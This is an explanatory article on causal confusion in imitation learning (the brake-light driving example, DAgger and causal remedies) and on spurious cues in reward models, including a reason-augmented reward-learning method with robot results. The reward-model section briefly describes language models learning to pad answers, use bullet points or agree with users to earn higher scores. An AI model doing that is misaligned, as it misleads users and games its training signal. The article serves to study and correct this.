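de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe two models that learn to drive from a human driver's recordings. One sees the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other sees the same pictures with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's actions well, but only the second drives well. The first has learned to brake when the brake light is on.

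The rule "brake if the light is on" can be very accurate in training. Suppose the driver brakes for ten consecutive video frames in every hundred, and the light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking in the frame before. The rule is wrong only in the first frame of braking and the first frame after it, so it is right 98% of the time. In training, the light came on because a human braked for other reasons. A car that drives itself by this rule will never start to brake, because its light stays off until it does.

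The light is an effect of braking, but it correlates with the driver's next action because both depend on what happened a moment earlier. Recordings from other cities would show the same correlation, so a method that looks for relations that hold in every environment might keep it. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, in which one model also received the car's own recent path. It predicted the recorded driving better than the model without the path, but it drove only about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions.

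Their remedy has two stages. The first trains a single network to imitate the expert with any subset of the inputs. For $n$ inputs, a list $G$ of $n$ zeros and ones marks which of them the network may use:

$$\pi_G(X) = f(X \odot G,\; G)$$

Here $X$ holds the inputs, and $\odot$ sets to zero those that $G$ excludes. Training draws a new $G$ at random each time, so the network learns a separate policy for each of the $2^n$ sets of inputs the expert might have been responding to.

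The second stage finds the right $G$ by letting some of these policies drive. Suppose there are only two inputs, the road and the light. The policy that uses only the road earns a total reward of 10, the one that uses both earns 2, and the ones that use only the light or neither input earn 0. Policies that use the road average 6 points more than those that don't, and policies that use the light average 4 points less, so the algorithm keeps the road and drops the light. Because it estimates one effect for each input, it doesn't have to try every subset.

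If letting a bad policy drive is too dangerous, the algorithm can query the expert instead. It picks situations where the candidate policies' actions differ most, such as when a pedestrian is in the road and the brake light is off. The policy that relies on the light would drive on, and the one that relies on the view of the road would brake, so the expert's answer helps settle which is right.

On two simulated control tasks, trying out policies identified the true causes within tens of attempts. Asking the expert a few questions also helped, but recovered only part of the lost performance. DAgger, the standard alternative, repeatedly asks the expert what to do in situations the learner gets into. It needed hundreds of answers on one task and tens of thousands on the other to reach similar rewards.

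DAgger uses no causal graph. It adds the missing cases, such as pedestrians with the brake light off, to the training data and then trains the model as usual. Knowledge of the causal structure therefore wasn't strictly necessary here, but looking for it directly took far fewer questions. Both methods rely on information from the expert or the environment that the original recordings lacked.

The remedy has so far worked in fairly simple settings. It needs inputs that separate causes from irrelevant factors, and it did worse when de Haan and colleagues deliberately mixed the inputs together. On Atari video games, where a network first had to extract such inputs from the screen, asking the expert was ineffective, though trying out policies still helped. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes a simpler method that needs no access to the environment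 during training, for cases where designers already know that the misleading cue is the previous action. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) proposes varying the starting conditions to find which inputs to hide.

Researchers have not found a general solution. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (November 2026), each form of the problem has needed its own fix or expensive expert help, and nobody has shown that a fix for one form works on another. The paper also notes that some researchers reject the causal description and attribute the problem to a distribution shift that the learner's own actions create. The brake light example fits both descriptions, because when the car fails to brake, it ends up in situations that were missing from the recordings.

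### Spurious cues in reward models

Developers also train language models on people's judgments. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. The language model then learns to produce answers that score well. The usual formula turns the scores $r$ of two answers into the probability that a person prefers the first:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

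The comparisons used to train a reward model record which answer a person preferred but not why. If the better answers also tend to be longer, use bullet points or agree with the user, the reward model can learn to score those features instead of quality. Training a language model to earn higher scores then encourages it to produce more of them, which can break their original link to quality, since padding makes an answer longer without making it better.

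Reward models can learn the wrong features even from large numbers of comparisons. *Causal Machine Learning* describes experiments on three robot tasks in which this happened. Information about which feature mattered would help, and in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) provide it by attaching a reason to each preference.

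In their example, a robot arm should pick up the larger of two boxes. The larger box is red in every training comparison, so a reward model can explain all the preferences by color. The reason "because the box is larger" removes the ambiguity for a human reader. Their method is designed to make the reward model use it too:

1. A network turns a recording $\tau$ of the robot's attempt into a list of numbers, $\phi(\tau)$. A language model that stays fixed turns the task description into a similar list, $\theta$, and the reason into another, $\psi$. The reward is $r = \phi(\tau)^\top\theta$.
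2. The method splits $\phi(\tau)$ into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a remainder at right angles to it:

$$\phi_\parallel = \frac{\phi^\top\psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_\perp = \phi - \phi_\parallel$$

3. This also splits the reward into $r_\parallel + r_\perp$. Training requires $r_\parallel$ alone to predict which attempt the person preferred.
4. A penalty, $(r_\perp(\tau_A) - r_\perp(\tau_B))^2$, pushes the remainder to be equal for the two attempts, so that it cannot explain the preference.
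5. A further penalty stops $r_\parallel$ from taking over the whole reward, because the remainder may hold other information about the task.

These steps alone do not prevent the network from representing color in the direction meant for size. Using several tasks with the same reason probably discourages this. In the experiments, the larger cube was red when the robot had to pick it up or pull it, and blue when it had to push or place it, so size fits the shared reason in all four tasks but neither color does.

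Hwang and colleagues then swapped the colors. The table covers the version in which the reward model received camera images, and gives the average share of pairs in which it scored the right attempt higher.

| Training | Original colors | Swapped colors |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences, one task at a time | 95.3% | 32.3% |
| Preferences, four tasks together | 96.4% | 70.5% |
| Preferences and reasons, without the split | 96.5% | 88.9% |
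| Preferences and reasons, with the split | 99.3% | 98.5% |

Even without any causal method, training on four tasks together more than doubled accuracy after the swap, as expected from the coverage argument. Adding reasons raised accuracy much further, and splitting the reward raised it again. The full method's advantage over ordinary training on the four tasks was much smaller when the reward model received a direct description of the scene instead of images, averaging 87.8% after the swap against 86.4%.

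With only two tasks and no images, the full method reached 88% and ordinary training reached 71%. In the same setup, the full method kept improving as comparisons per task increased from 200 to 2,000, but ordinary training barely improved. People may not need to explain every choice. With reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons, accuracy on the picking task after the swap was 78%, compared with 54% for a model trained on that task without reasons.

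The experiments used simulated robots, and programs generated both the preferences and the reasons, so every reason was true. Human reasons are less reliable, since someone swayed by an answer's length or confident tone may sincerely say they chose it for its accuracy. Hwang and colleagues did not test the method on language models, where features such as length and accuracy are harder to separate than a cube's color and size.
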